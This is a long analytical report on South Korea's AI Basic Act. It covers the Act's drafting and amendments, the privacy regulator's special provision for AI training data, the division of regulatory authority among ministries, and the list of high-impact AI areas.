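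The PIPC must also check regularly that organisations keep to the terms. It must stop the processing if an organisation obtained approval by deception, no longer meets the conditions, or has no good reason for failing to start within six months, or if the project clearly can no longer achieve its purpose. The rule is less clear about models that a company has already trained. To act on those, the PIPC might need its general power to order corrections, which it used against Alipay.

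The robotaxi developer has a fairly strong application. It can show that blurring removes information about where pedestrians are looking, and it can present fewer accidents as a public benefit, since BKL advises applicants not to rely on technical progress or business efficiency alone. Showing that the risk is manifestly low is harder, because the cars also film people outside clinics, churches and their own homes. The developer could reduce that risk by never running face recognition on the footage and by deleting each batch after training. An image of a face becomes sensitive data under PIPA only when someone processes it to identify the person, so the developer might not have to submit a risk assessment, depending on the final decree.

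Even with approval, the developer could use only its own footage. The special provision covers new uses of data that an organisation already holds, but not new collection or supply to third parties, so the developer could not rely on it to buy unmasked video from a dashcam company. This favours companies that already have a lot of data, such as large platforms, over start-ups that have yet to find users.

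### The draft decree

The PIPC published a draft amendment to PIPA's enforcement decree on 23 November 2026 and is taking comments until 4 January 2027, as 이 (2026) reports in *개인정보위, AI 개발 특례 시행령 입법예고*. According to 박, the draft would require organisations to name a person responsible for the data and to delete it once they no longer need it. Developers of technology that poses a high risk to privacy would have to assess the risks in advance and strictly control who can see and use the data, 박 adds. The PIPC also has to write notices on the details, such as the shorter procedure for similar cases. After the comment period ends, companies will have about nine weeks before the special provision takes effect.

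### The case for the provision and the case against

Companies argue that masking removes information a model needs to learn. Shin & Kim reported in May 2026 that industry had long complained that models trained on anonymised or pseudonymised video, voice and images performed poorly. The complaint is plausible for speech and street scenes, where tone or movement carries the meaning, but weaker for ordinary tables of customer data. The condition about masked data is roughly right, if the PIPC asks for evidence rather than accepting the applicant's word.

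Civil society groups oppose any use of raw data without consent. In January 2026 a coalition including the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions criticised the draft national AI action plan for treating a change in the law to allow this as settled. They argued that the change would hand people's data, in its original form, to a few AI companies. In August, civic groups made a last attempt to stop the bill, as Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage*.

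Their objection has merit because the people in the data have little part in the procedure. The PIPC can waive a company's duty to tell people where it got their data, and a pedestrian would have to read the PIPC's website to learn that a robotaxi company was training on street video. None of the conditions excludes the data of users who earlier refused to let a company train on it. It would be up to the PIPC to protect those users through the terms it attaches.

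The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min makes a different criticism in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* (Min, 2026). Data protection law normally sets limits and holds companies responsible for staying within them, but the special provision moves the decision to the regulator. Min asks, "Who supervises the supervisor?" The 15-day procedure makes this question more pressing, because the first approval for street video would largely determine the outcome for every later developer with a similar project, and few people outside the PIPC would have had a chance to comment on it.

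The PIPC's main argument, made in its press release, is that exemptions under laws meant to promote industry had not protected privacy well enough, and that the rule belonged in the general privacy law, under the PIPC's supervision. Its chair, Song Kyung-hee, said the provision would widen the use of personal data within a framework for supervision. This is a good reply to people who prefer the sandbox, where companies were already using unmasked video, but it does not answer Min's criticism, because the safeguard it offers is the PIPC's own supervision. The PIPC will also have to judge whether a project benefits society, which takes different skills from judging whether data are secure, and it has also promised to support timely AI development.

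### A bill on training data that are not personal

PIPA does not directly govern training data that contain no personal data, such as weather records, machine logs or most computer code. On 26 June 2026 Lee Hoon-ki, a Democratic Party legislator, and nine colleagues proposed an amendment to the AI Basic Act stating that developers may use such data to develop and train AI. They want to close what they see as a legal gap, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. Legislators filed nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, including this one. Copyright is the harder question for such a rule, because it protects much of the text and code that developers want, whether or not the material contains personal data.

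## How the AI Basic Act was written and rewritten

Lee Hoon-ki's bill on training data is one of many attempts to change a law that has been in force for less than a year. Legislators began work on a general AI law in July 2020. They passed one in December 2024 and amended it about three weeks before it took effect.

### "Permit first, regulate later"

Korea's early AI policy was mainly about industry. According to Lee (2025), in *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*, a 2019 government strategy aimed to catch up with the United States and Europe, and a general AI law became a prospect only in July 2020. The 21st National Assembly had opened a few weeks earlier. Over the next two and a half years, its members introduced a series of AI bills, some about funding and training, others about who is responsible for what an algorithm does.

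In February 2023 a subcommittee of the Assembly's science and broadcasting committee merged seven of these bills into one text. Its guiding principle was "permit first, regulate later". Anyone could develop AI and release products built on it, and the state could restrict this only if it endangered people's lives, safety or rights or seriously damaged public order. The text also included some duties for AI in "high-risk areas", such as telling users in advance that a service ran on AI. Korea's regulatory sandboxes already applied the same principle to single products, but the 2023 text would have extended it to AI in general, without a time limit or supervisor.

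Civil society groups opposed the principle from the start. In the summer of 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, asked the Speaker of the Assembly to remove it. The objection is strongest for harms that nobody reports. If the state may act only after damage becomes visible, it will investigate a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, though too late to prevent the accident. It will hardly ever act on unfair decisions, because a job applicant whom a scoring system wrongly rejects will probably never find out why.

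Supporters of the principle could answer that ChatGPT was only a few months old, and that any list of dangers drawn up in early 2023 would soon be out of date. That is a good reason to keep the list short and easy to amend, but a weaker one for stopping the state from acting on known dangers.

The full committee never voted on the text. Its members spent much of the term fighting over control of public broadcasters, which the committee also oversees. Under the Constitution, pending bills expire when an Assembly's term ends, so the text lapsed in May 2024.

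### Nineteen bills and one vote

The 22nd Assembly opened on 30 May 2024, and its members soon introduced 19 new bills. Shin & Kim list five from the ruling People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two that members of both camps sponsored jointly. All 19 date from the new Assembly, as Choi confirms in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, although Lee writes that the Assembly debated and merged them over four years. The final text took less than seven months, though the debate as a whole took more than four years.

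By November the parties had overcome a stalemate. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* reported that they were close to agreeing on the AI bill and on repealing an unpopular law that had reduced subsidies for phone buyers. The science and broadcasting committee approved the merged AI bill on 26 November.

A week later, late on 3 December, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law. According to Lee Jae-myung, then the opposition leader, both he and officials in Yoon's office at first took the broadcast for an AI-generated video. The Assembly overturned the decree within hours and impeached Yoon on 14 December. On 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act, with 260 of its 300 members in favour, one against and three abstaining. The next day the Assembly impeached the acting president as well.

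The Act no longer contained the permit-first principle. But its drafters also left out or weakened several things that critics of the 2023 text had wanted:

- **Bans.** The EU's law prohibits some uses of AI outright. Korean civil society groups wanted a similar list, and the Act has none.
- **Impact assessment.** Businesses that use high-impact AI in their products must only "make efforts" to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights beforehand. As an incentive, state bodies are to give preference to high-impact products that have gone through an assessment.
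- **Sanctions.** MSIT cannot fine a company simply for neglecting its safety duties for high-impact AI. It must first order the company to correct the problem, and can fine it only for ignoring the order.

The drafters also replaced "high-risk" with "high-impact", a milder word for much the same idea.

Each side had reasons to vote for this text. Most of the Act promotes the industry, including provisions on start-ups, skilled workers and exports. It also gave a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute and the National AI Committee, which Yoon's government had already launched. The opposition got binding duties for high-impact and generative AI.

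Other laws had already dealt with the AI problems that worried the public most. Since December 2023 the election law has banned campaigning with deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of real people, in the 90 days before a vote. In September 2024, after a wave of sexual deepfakes of teenage girls, the Assembly made even watching such material a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison. Lee criticises the AI Basic Act for not addressing these abuses directly. Leaving them out probably helped the bill pass, because the parties did not have to settle questions of criminal law and election speech in it.

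Lawmakers also left the hardest questions about business to the enforcement decree: the exact scope of high-impact AI, the computation threshold for very large models and the details of compliance. Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* reports that Yoo Sang-im, then science minister, called the vote a beginning. The 260-to-1 vote shows broad agreement that Korea should have an AI law, but it is much weaker evidence of agreement on how strict the law should be.

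### The decree and the calls for delay

The disagreement surfaced within months. In early 2025, MSIT set up a team to draft the detailed rules under the Act, while companies and some legislators asked for more time. In April, Hwang Jung-a, a Democratic Party legislator who had sponsored one of the 19 merged bills, proposed postponing the duties on business by three years, to January 2029. Supporters of a delay argued that immature rules would hold back Korean developers at a critical moment, and doubted that the detailed rules would be ready by January 2026. Lee lists MSIT among those who argued that immature rules would hold back developers.

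Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025, so the party that had been in opposition when the Act passed now had to put it into effect. MSIT presented a first draft of the decree in September, which already contained the threshold of 10^26 operations. The ministry promised a grace period without fines but did not say how long it would last. The formal draft, which MSIT opened for public comment on 12 November, set the period at a minimum of one year.

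A week later the European Commission proposed to delay the EU's own rules for high-risk AI, which gave the Korean critics a new argument, but MSIT did not follow. The comment period closed on 22 December, and two days later the ministry announced that it would finalise the decree without major changes. Comments had focused on definitions, transparency, safety duties and high-impact AI (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties and pledged to enforce them flexibly. Two days is little time to weigh 40 days of comments, so MSIT had probably settled the main points before the period ended.

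A grace period and a postponement may both spare a company a fine, but they differ in law. Postponing the duties would have required another act of the National Assembly, and no company would have had to comply until 2029. Under the grace period, the duties apply from the first day, but MSIT refrains from imposing fines. MSIT could arrange this on its own and can end it without asking the Assembly.

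MSIT's decision to pause fines was reasonable. Companies still have to work out now which of their systems the Act covers, and the ministry can learn from their questions before it starts to punish mistakes. The pause was also a small concession, because a large developer would hardly notice the Act's maximum fine of 30 million won. Companies that lobbied for a delay were probably more worried about the cost of compliance and the damage a public finding would do to their reputation, and both concerns remain while fines are paused.

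### An amendment before the first day

The National Assembly passed an amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025. Some sources give 31 December, probably because the news came out that day. MLex (2025) reported on the morning of the 31st, Korean time, that the vote took place "late Tuesday", the 30th, and Shin & Kim give the same date. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute, the government promulgated the amendment as Act No. 21311 on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. English commentaries from 2025 therefore describe a version of the Act that never applied in exactly that form.

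The Assembly had merged nine bills into this amendment, which mostly gave a legal basis to plans the government had already announced. It gave the National AI Strategy Committee its present name and structure and provided for a national AI research institute. *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the amendment also included measures to prepare for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The amendment did not postpone the duties on business.

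The changes to the committee took effect with the Act in January. Other parts needed a revised decree. MSIT published a draft on 21 May 2026 and took comments until 19 June, and the government approved it on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). The remaining provisions took effect on 21 July.

Of these, the rule on public purchasing may matter most. Article 16 now requires state bodies to give priority consideration to AI products and services when they buy goods or commission work. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a product qualifies under the draft decree if the Korea AI promotion association confirms that it uses AI or MSIT names it in a notice. The firm expects this confirmation to become a key requirement for selling AI to the state.

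The 2024 Act gave companies preference in state purchasing for assessing how high-impact AI affects people's rights, and that preference remains. The new preference rewards companies just for using AI. The association, an industry body whose members sell AI products, does not have to find that a product works better than an ordinary one. State bodies only have to consider AI products first, so an official can still choose something else but may have to explain why.

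The amendment also lets the state and local governments pay some or all of the cost of AI services for people who have difficulty using them. The draft decree covered disabled people, those aged 65 or over and recipients of basic welfare, along with the jobseekers and other groups it added to the definition of vulnerable people. It also covered science and engineering workers and talented people at universities outside the capital region. Many people in these last two groups need no help with AI, so part of this provision is regional and industrial policy.

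The amendment lets ministries use the government's fund of funds, which invests in private venture capital funds, to support AI start-ups. A ministry can consult the minister for small businesses and ask Korea Venture Investment, the fund's manager, to draw up an investment plan for AI. Universities and companies can also set up AI research institutes with the science minister's permission and receive state support for them.

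A further amendment, which the cabinet approved on 13 October 2026, will require anyone who produces training data in a government-funded project to supply them to AI Hub from April 2027. MSIT has run this public platform since 2018 for universities and small companies that cannot gather enough data themselves. At the end of 2025 it offered 945 datasets from government projects, according to 김. The contractor may withhold data if it judges that sharing them would reveal trade secrets, infringe privacy or copyright, or endanger national security. Because the contractor makes the first decision and has the most to gain from keeping the data, the duty will have little effect unless the decree defines these exceptions narrowly.

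These changes deal with money, data and institutions, but they do not address the companies' main complaint. When the July provisions took effect, six months after the Act came into force, industry was still unsure how to tell whether a system counts as high-impact, according to 이데일리.

### The rewriting of 2026

MSIT began preparing a broader revision two months after the Act took effect. In late March 2026 it formed a study group of about 50 people, with separate divisions for legal scholars, industry and civil society. Each division discusses the problems on its own, and the whole group then tries to reconcile the results. Civil society groups have a formal role in this process, which they lacked when a subcommittee wrote the 2023 text.

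In September a smaller drafting group began turning the discussions into legal wording. It consists of the study group's division heads and experts who go through the text article by article. According to 이's article on the study group, the organisers brought in the division heads because written minutes had not conveyed what the participants meant. The drafters are also looking at AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and robots and other machines that AI controls.

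The National Information Society Agency, the public body running the process for MSIT, is considering two or more versions of an article where opinions are sharply divided. This is more honest than a compromise vague enough for each side to read as a victory, but it passes the hardest choices back to the ministry and the Assembly, much as the 2024 Act left them to the decree.

Legislators filed nine bills over the summer without waiting for the study group. Their subjects include the labelling of AI-made content, the use of AI to manage workers, and high-risk models and agents. One, from Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party, would require public bodies to carry out a security review before they use AI and to control its access to their systems. Another would add children and teenagers to the groups the Act treats as vulnerable. By 7 August, seven of the bills were before the science and broadcasting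 committee and the other two were still open for public comment, according to 안. The drafting group is considering the main points of these bills too.

The number of separate AI laws has also grown. On 9 June 2026 the government promulgated a special act on AI data centres. According to 강, the act lets companies apply for permits through MSIT, sets deadlines for the authorities, and exempts some data centres outside the capital region from an assessment of their effect on the power grid. The act on AI in the public sector was also in force by November.

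The National AI Strategy Committee's framework of 6 November was a response to this growth. The committee counted 477 AI bills in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term, or roughly 16 a month compared with three or four. The figures overstate the amount of AI regulation, since a farming bill that mentions AI in passing counts as much as one that would ban a product, but they do show how quickly the number of possible contradictions is growing. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said that putting the AI Basic Act at the centre would make the law predictable for companies and reassure the public.

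According to 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, the framework sorts AI legislation into four fields: developing AI, spreading its use, making it safe and trustworthy, and preventing misuse. Besides the preference for amending existing laws, it gives two rules of thumb for how strict new law should be. For businesses, ministries should clarify existing standards before adding new duties. But if misuse of AI actually threatens people's lives, bodies or fundamental rights and existing law cannot deal with it, the government should legislate quickly.

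The second rule resembles the 2023 principle in that the state acts only once a danger becomes real, but the Act's duties now apply in the meantime. How much this difference matters depends on the revision. If clarifying the standards means relaxing them, Korea will have moved part of the way back to "permit first".

The framework binds legislators even less than it binds ministries. The committee will help ministries apply it and check whether they do, but members of the Assembly introduce the great majority of Korean bills and can still propose whatever they like. The framework may not make the law more stable either. If the AI Basic Act becomes the default place for new AI rules, the Assembly will have to amend it more often, and companies may find one law that changes every few months as hard to follow as several laws that change less often.

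MSIT planned to move ahead with the revision in the fourth quarter of 2026, after consulting other government bodies. By early December, Korean media had not reported a government bill.

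## Which body has authority over which AI question

The revision that MSIT is preparing will affect several other authorities, because Korea has no single AI regulator. MSIT enforces the AI Basic Act, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by an international law firm, expects other agencies to keep handling AI problems in their own fields. They do so under laws that mostly predate the Act. This was the division in early December 2026:

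| Question | Authority | Main law | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a system high-impact AI, and does the business behind it meet its duties? | MSIT | AI Basic Act | Confirm a system's status, investigate, order corrections, fine up to 30 million won |
| May a company use personal data to build or run AI? | PIPC | PIPA | Investigate, order corrections or deletion, impose penalties based on revenue |
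| May a medical AI product go on sale? | Ministry of Food and Drug Safety | Medical Devices Act, Digital Medical Products Act | Approve or refuse the product |
| May a lender rely on an AI credit score? | Financial Services Commission | Credit Information Act and other financial laws | Supervise and sanction financial firms |
| Does an employer hire fairly? | Ministry of Employment and Labor | Fair Hiring Procedure Act, equal employment law | Inspect employers, order corrections |
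| Does an online service protect its users? | Media and Communications Commission | Telecommunications and network laws | Order safety measures |
| Does an AI company compete fairly? | Korea Fair Trade Commission | Competition law | Order changes, impose penalties |
| How do public bodies use AI? | Ministry of the Interior and Safety | The 2026 act on AI in the public sector | Set rules for listing and publishing AI services |

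One product can be subject to several sets of rules. Software that reads X-rays needs approval as a medical device, a legal basis for using the patient data it relies on, and the safety measures that the AI Basic Act requires of high-impact AI.

### MSIT

MSIT has the widest powers under the Act. Every three years it draws up a master plan for AI policy after consulting other agencies and local governments, and the National AI Strategy Committee approves the plan. The current plan, for 2026 to 2028, carries both bodies' names. MSIT also runs most of the industry support, including training data and help for small companies.

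A business must decide for itself whether its AI is high-impact. If it is unsure, it can ask the Minister of Science and ICT, who may consult an expert committee before answering. This power matters to other regulators because the ministry may well end up classifying AI used in hospitals, banks or railways, fields that other ministries know better.

MSIT can also demand documents, send officials to a company's premises, and order it to stop or correct a violation. On 17 December 2024, Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to this power in the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee because it was not in the original text and appeared only in the merged bill, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. His objection to the procedure was reasonable, but MSIT could hardly check compliance with the Act without access to company records.

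MSIT has much less power over other public bodies. If a ministry or a city writes its own AI ethics standards, for example, the science minister may only comment on whether they fit the national principles, according to *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a Vietnamese summary of the Act from the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal.

### What the Committee can and cannot order

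The National AI Strategy Committee decides on the master plan, research and investment strategies, and policy for high-impact AI. It also looks for regulations that hold back the industry. It can send recommendations and opinions to government agencies and AI businesses. If it recommends that an agency change a law or system, the agency must draw up a plan to do so.

The Committee cannot investigate a company, fine it, or confirm whether its system is high-impact. It also cannot issue a decree or amend an act, and companies are not legally required to follow its advice.

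*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation of technology, argues that the duty to draw up a plan is a serious mistake because it makes the Committee a "de facto master regulator" with broad but shallow expertise. ITIF would limit the Committee to national strategy and allocating money, and leave regulation to the ministries that understand medical devices, trading algorithms or self-driving cars.

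The worry about expertise is reasonable, but the label exaggerates the Committee's legal power. An agency has to produce a plan, but it still writes the rules itself. The Committee's influence comes mostly from its chair, the president, who could tell ministers to change a regulation even if the Committee did not exist. The PIPC is a partial exception because it decides its cases independently, and the Act gives the Committee no part in them.

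The Committee's second source of influence is the budget. The government's AI budget rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion won in 2026, and ITIF expected the Committee's subcommittees to review and align it. A ministry that wants funds for an AI project therefore has reason to cooperate with the Committee.

### The reorganisation of 2025

President Yoon opened the first Committee on 26 September 2024, according to South Korea's presidential office. It was based on a presidential decree and was mostly advisory. Lee Jae-myung promised in his election campaign to lead AI policy himself, and on 4 September 2025 a new decree replaced the Committee's rules. According to Digital Policy Alert, the old members' terms ended, but the Committee's earlier decisions remained valid.

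According to Shin & Kim, the Committee gained the tasks of coordinating ministries' AI policies and projects and checking whether ministries carried them out. It grew from 45 to 50 members and from one vice-chair to three, and the private-sector vice-chair became full-time. The ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small businesses joined. Each participating ministry had to name a vice-minister as its chief AI officer, and these officers meet in a council with deputy heads of local governments.

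When the government announced the plan in July 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported concern that ministries would compete harder over AI policy under a body that could decide for all of them. Ministries had clashed before. At the Judiciary Committee meeting of December 2024, on the day of the vote, a culture ministry director asked for a clause requiring AI companies to disclose their training data. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that Han Duck-soo, then acting president, had settled the matter that morning, and that the director had apparently bypassed the hierarchy. With a coordinating body, ministries could at least have such disputes a few months earlier.

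The AI Basic Act, as the Assembly passed it in 2024, provided for a committee of up to 45 members with one vice-chair. An amendment in December 2025 kept this old model from returning when the Act took effect. *South Korea's AI Framework Act Takes Effect* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) gives the new maximum as 60 members and the term as five years.

MLex read the reorganisation as a deliberate shift from an industry-centred model to a broader strategy that includes security and oversight, and the new ministers fit that reading. The main goal did not change, though, because Yoon's Committee also aimed to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

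In practice the full Committee seldom meets. A 2026 count by Digital Today listed about 300 subcommittee meetings and only two plenary meetings. A steering committee meets every two weeks. The third plenary, on 6 November, adopted the framework for AI legislation with vice-chair Ha Jung-woo presiding, according to 김.

### The AI Safety Institute

The Act does not let the AI Safety Institute demand access to a model or order a company to change one. Companies that train very large models report on their safety measures to the science minister. Article 12 lets the minister establish the institute and the government may fund it. It operates under MSIT as part of a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Its tasks are to analyse risks, develop evaluation methods and safety technology, and work with counterparts abroad.

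Most of the institute's work needs cooperation more than force, and a company may speak more openly to researchers who cannot fine it. But the institute depends on MSIT for its place in the system. If its tests showed that a model the government had paid for was unsafe, MSIT would have to decide what to do about a project it was also promoting. ITIF wants the Assembly to authorise the institute to test AI systems already in use in high-impact sectors and publish the results. Publication would give the institute some influence without making it a regulator.

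### Article 5 and the sector laws

Under Article 5 of the AI Basic Act, the Act applies to AI unless another law contains a special provision, which then takes precedence. Under the same article, other laws on AI should fit the Act's purpose when the Assembly passes or amends them. The first rule affects companies directly. The second is mostly a guideline for legislators, since a later act of the Assembly ranks as high as this one.

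The Credit Information Act already lets people ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment and for a correction if it rests on wrong data, so lenders follow that law on both points. The AI Basic Act covers what the credit law leaves open, such as the duty to say in advance that a service uses high-impact AI.

In December 2024, Democratic Party legislator Kim Hyun rejected the culture ministry's clause on training data, arguing that the bill already deferred to special provisions in other laws. But the Copyright Act did not require disclosure of training data, so Article 5 of the bill had no rule to defer to. The bill's supporters avoided a fight over copyright but left the question of disclosure open.

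Under a separate rule in Article 34, a business that has taken equivalent measures under another law counts as having taken the measures the Act requires for high-impact AI. Sun Gyoo Kang's *South Korea's AI Framework Act and Its Obligations for Businesses* (2025) lists those measures, which include a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, user protection, human oversight and records. For example, a company that has already set up risk management to get its AI diagnostic device approved should not need a second risk management system for MSIT.

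The rule covers only the measures for high-impact AI, not the duty to notify users or the safety duties for very large models. Approval from the drug safety ministry does not guarantee compliance with the high-impact measures, because a device can be clinically safe even if its maker has no plan for explaining its results. Because MSIT enforces Article 34, it will have to judge in hard cases whether another ministry's requirements are "equivalent" to its own.

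### MSIT and the privacy regulator

Both MSIT and the PIPC have claims to authority over generative AI, hiring tools and training data. Hong Jong-hyun (2025), in *Constitutional Review on the Establishment of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI and data protection agencies can end up arguing over jurisdiction when they should cooperate, and calls for a system of cooperation between the two fields of law.

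MSIT and the PIPC have no known public dispute over the AI Basic Act, and no known formal agreement or joint procedure for AI cases. But their guidance overlaps. The PIPC started earlier, announcing a policy in August 2023 with principles for each stage of AI development. On 19 December 2024, a week before the Assembly passed the Act, it published a model for managing privacy risks in AI. The model covers both developers, who decide how to use data, and service providers, who can foresee how a system's output will affect people, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. In its August 2025 guide to generative AI, the PIPC asks companies to define a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, the firm says.

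MSIT also deals with foreseeable misuse. One of its five guidelines covers how to assess AI's effects on fundamental rights, including privacy. A company that follows both regulators' advice may therefore assess the same system twice, using different forms and categories. Neither set of guidelines is binding, so they cannot legally conflict, but each regulator is likely to judge the company by its own guidelines.

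Both bodies will also grant exemptions. MSIT keeps its regulatory sandbox, and the PIPC will decide on requests under the AI special provision, so a company that wants to train on unmasked video may soon be able to apply to either.

A company cannot rely on leniency from one regulator in a case before the other. MSIT's grace period covers fines under the AI Basic Act, but the PIPC can still penalise the same company for the same system if it misuses personal data.

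### An AI video interview

Suppose a supermarket chain with 2,000 employees uses a video-interview tool from a software company. Applicants record their answers, and the tool scores the answers. The chain rejects everyone below a certain score, and one rejected applicant wants to know why.

The AI Basic Act places most of the duties on the software company. CSET's translation lists employment assessments that significantly affect a person's rights as a high-impact area. The software company must check whether its tool qualifies as high-impact and can ask MSIT to confirm. It must also notify its users in advance and take the measures in Article 34.

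The Act defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service, which here is the supermarket chain. Shin & Kim explain that a business that only uses AI output to make its own content is a user, not an AI business operator, and the same reasoning should apply to an employer that only uses a tool to choose staff. The applicant is an "affected person", someone whose rights the system significantly affects. The software company can therefore fulfil its duty to notify users by telling the chain, and the Act does not clearly require anyone to tell the applicant.

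PIPA places the main responsibility on the chain, which collects the videos and decides what to do with them. The software company is normally only its contractor, unless it keeps the videos to train its own model. The applicant can ask the chain to show or delete the data. Since nobody reviews the rejections, the applicant can also ask for an explanation and, unless an exception applies, a new decision by a human.

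Labour law adds a third set of rules. The Fair Hiring Procedure Act bars employers with at least 30 workers from demanding personal details irrelevant to the job, such as height, weight or region of origin. The Act was written for application forms, but a video reveals an applicant's appearance and accent without anyone asking. The labour ministry can check whether the employer demanded such details. An applicant who suspects discrimination can also complain to the National Human Rights Commission, though its recommendations are not binding.

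The authorities can ask different questions about the same rejection:

- **MSIT** can ask the software company for its risk management plan, its plan for explaining results and its records of human oversight. A complaint is enough for it to open an investigation.
- **The PIPC** can ask both companies what they did with the videos, and can ask the chain whether a person took part in the decision.
- **The labour ministry** can ask the chain what information it demanded and whether its selection was fair.

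PIPA requires the chain to explain the decision, but only the software company knows how the tool weighs an answer. The AI Basic Act requires the software company to have a plan for explaining the tool's results and main criteria as far as is technically feasible. The chain can use this information in its own explanation if the contract obliges the software company to pass it on. Otherwise the chain may have to explain a score it does not understand.

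The AI Basic Act requires human oversight of high-impact AI. If the chain complies by having a recruiter review every rejection, the decisions are no longer fully automated and the applicant loses the right to an explanation under Article 37-2 of PIPA. The applicant keeps that right if a supervisor only monitors the tool's overall performance. An employer could therefore improve its oversight and owe its applicants less information. The coming revision could fix this by giving people in the applicant's position a clear right to notice and an explanation, whether or not a human took part in the decision.

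### One ministry as promoter and regulator

The objection to MSIT's double role is that it has to police companies it also wants to succeed. It aims to increase AI investment and adoption and to make South Korea one of the top three AI powers, and a strict decision against a leading Korean developer would work against all three goals. This conflict can affect the ministry's decisions even if its officials act in good faith, because a minister hears from companies every week but hardly ever from rejected job applicants.

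The concern is strengthened by the Act's tilt toward industry. 양 describes the Act as a mixture of the European approach, which stresses fundamental rights, and the American one, which promotes industry, with somewhat more weight on industry. Digital Today reported that the Committee's full-time vice-chair resigned in May 2026 to run in a by-election, and that Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, took over the post. For a time, he therefore led both MSIT and the day-to-day work of the Committee that coordinates it. Ha Jung-woo held the post by October.

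Korea has separated promotion from supervision before. Until 2011 the science and education ministry both promoted nuclear energy and supervised its safety. After the Fukushima accident, the government moved supervision to a separate Nuclear Safety and Security Commission. The PIPC's independence since 2020 reflects a similar separation.

The case for MSIT is that AI supervision needs engineers who understand how developers build and test models, and MSIT and its research institutes already employ many of them. A new agency would compete for the same people and might take years to become competent. Companies, especially small ones without a legal department, also benefit from having one contact point for the Act. A ministry that works with the industry may also hear about problems earlier, because companies are less afraid of it than they would be of a separate agency.

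These arguments are strongest for very large models, where technical knowledge is scarce and no other ministry has much of it. They are weaker for hospitals, banks and hiring. ITIF argued against the Committee on the grounds that sector ministries know their own risks best, and in these areas the same argument applies to MSIT. The single contact point also covers only one law, so the supermarket chain would still have to deal with other regulators.

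The conflict of interest matters most when MSIT decides in a company's favour, for example by confirming that a system is not high-impact, because the company has no reason to object and the people the system assesses have no part in the procedure. MSIT could reduce the problem without a new agency by publishing these decisions with reasons and consulting the ministry responsible for the sector. A separate regulator would be worth its cost if MSIT's fines stay paused for long or if most of its confirmations favour the companies that ask.

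### Defence and national security

Article 4 of the AI Basic Act excludes AI only if it is used solely for national defence or security and falls within the categories set by presidential decree. The Act still applies to a company that sells the same image-recognition system to farmers and to the army, and to an ordinary office chatbot used by a defence ministry official.

Kim Yong-min, a Democratic Party legislator, criticised the exclusion in the Judiciary Committee two weeks after Yoon declared martial law. He argued that leaving the definition to a decree amounted to excluding everything. Citing the tracking of legislators' locations during martial law, he asked whether AI could be used for the same purpose. He wanted the Act to treat defence AI as high-impact. Yoo answered that the bill was a basic law and that the Assembly could pass a separate one for defence if necessary.

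The word "only" makes the exclusion narrower than Kim suggested, but he was right that the government controls it, because the government defines by decree which of its own systems are exempt from the law. His example is difficult because a tool for watching political opponents would probably have national security as its official purpose.

The separate law did not follow, and nearly two years later the Committee's framework of 6 November 2026 made closing the gap in defence and security one of its four principles. Ministries are to consider a separate act first in this field. The Committee can already discuss military AI. By September 2025 it had a subcommittee on defence and security, and the defence minister became a Committee member in the reorganisation.

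Until a dedicated act passes, military AI falls under the Constitution, the laws on the armed forces and weapons procurement, and the defence ministry's internal directives. PIPA offers limited protection, since most of its rules do not apply to personal data that the state collects for national security analysis. International humanitarian law also binds Korea, which has ratified the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, including one that uses AI. In September 2024, Korea hosted an international summit on military AI that produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" on matters such as human control.

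## Which uses count as high-impact AI

The AI Basic Act covers almost every AI product sold in Korea outside defence and national security, but its main duties on risk management, explanation, human oversight and record-keeping apply only to the few that count as high-impact AI. A business has to work out whether its system is high-impact before it can know what the Act requires, and many Korean companies are finding that difficult.

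### The ten areas

Article 2(4) defines high-impact AI as AI that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and that operates in a listed area. In CSET's translation of the Act as promulgated in January 2025, the list has ten named areas and a general eleventh entry. The examples here are illustrations, and a system like them would still have to meet the first half of the definition.

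1. Energy supply: software that decides how much power each plant feeds into the grid.
2. Drinking water production: a model that sets the chlorine dose at a treatment plant.
3. Health care services: a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency.
4. Medical devices, including digital ones: software that looks for tumours in CT scans.
5. Nuclear materials and facilities: a monitor that detects abnormal pressure in a reactor.
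6. Biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests: a tool that matches a suspect's face against CCTV footage.
7. Judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan assessments: a tool that scores job applicants.
8. Major operations of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems: a driverless taxi.
9. Decisions by the state, local governments and public institutions that affect the public: a system that checks who qualifies for a benefit.
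10. Student assessment from early childhood to secondary school: an automatic essay marker.

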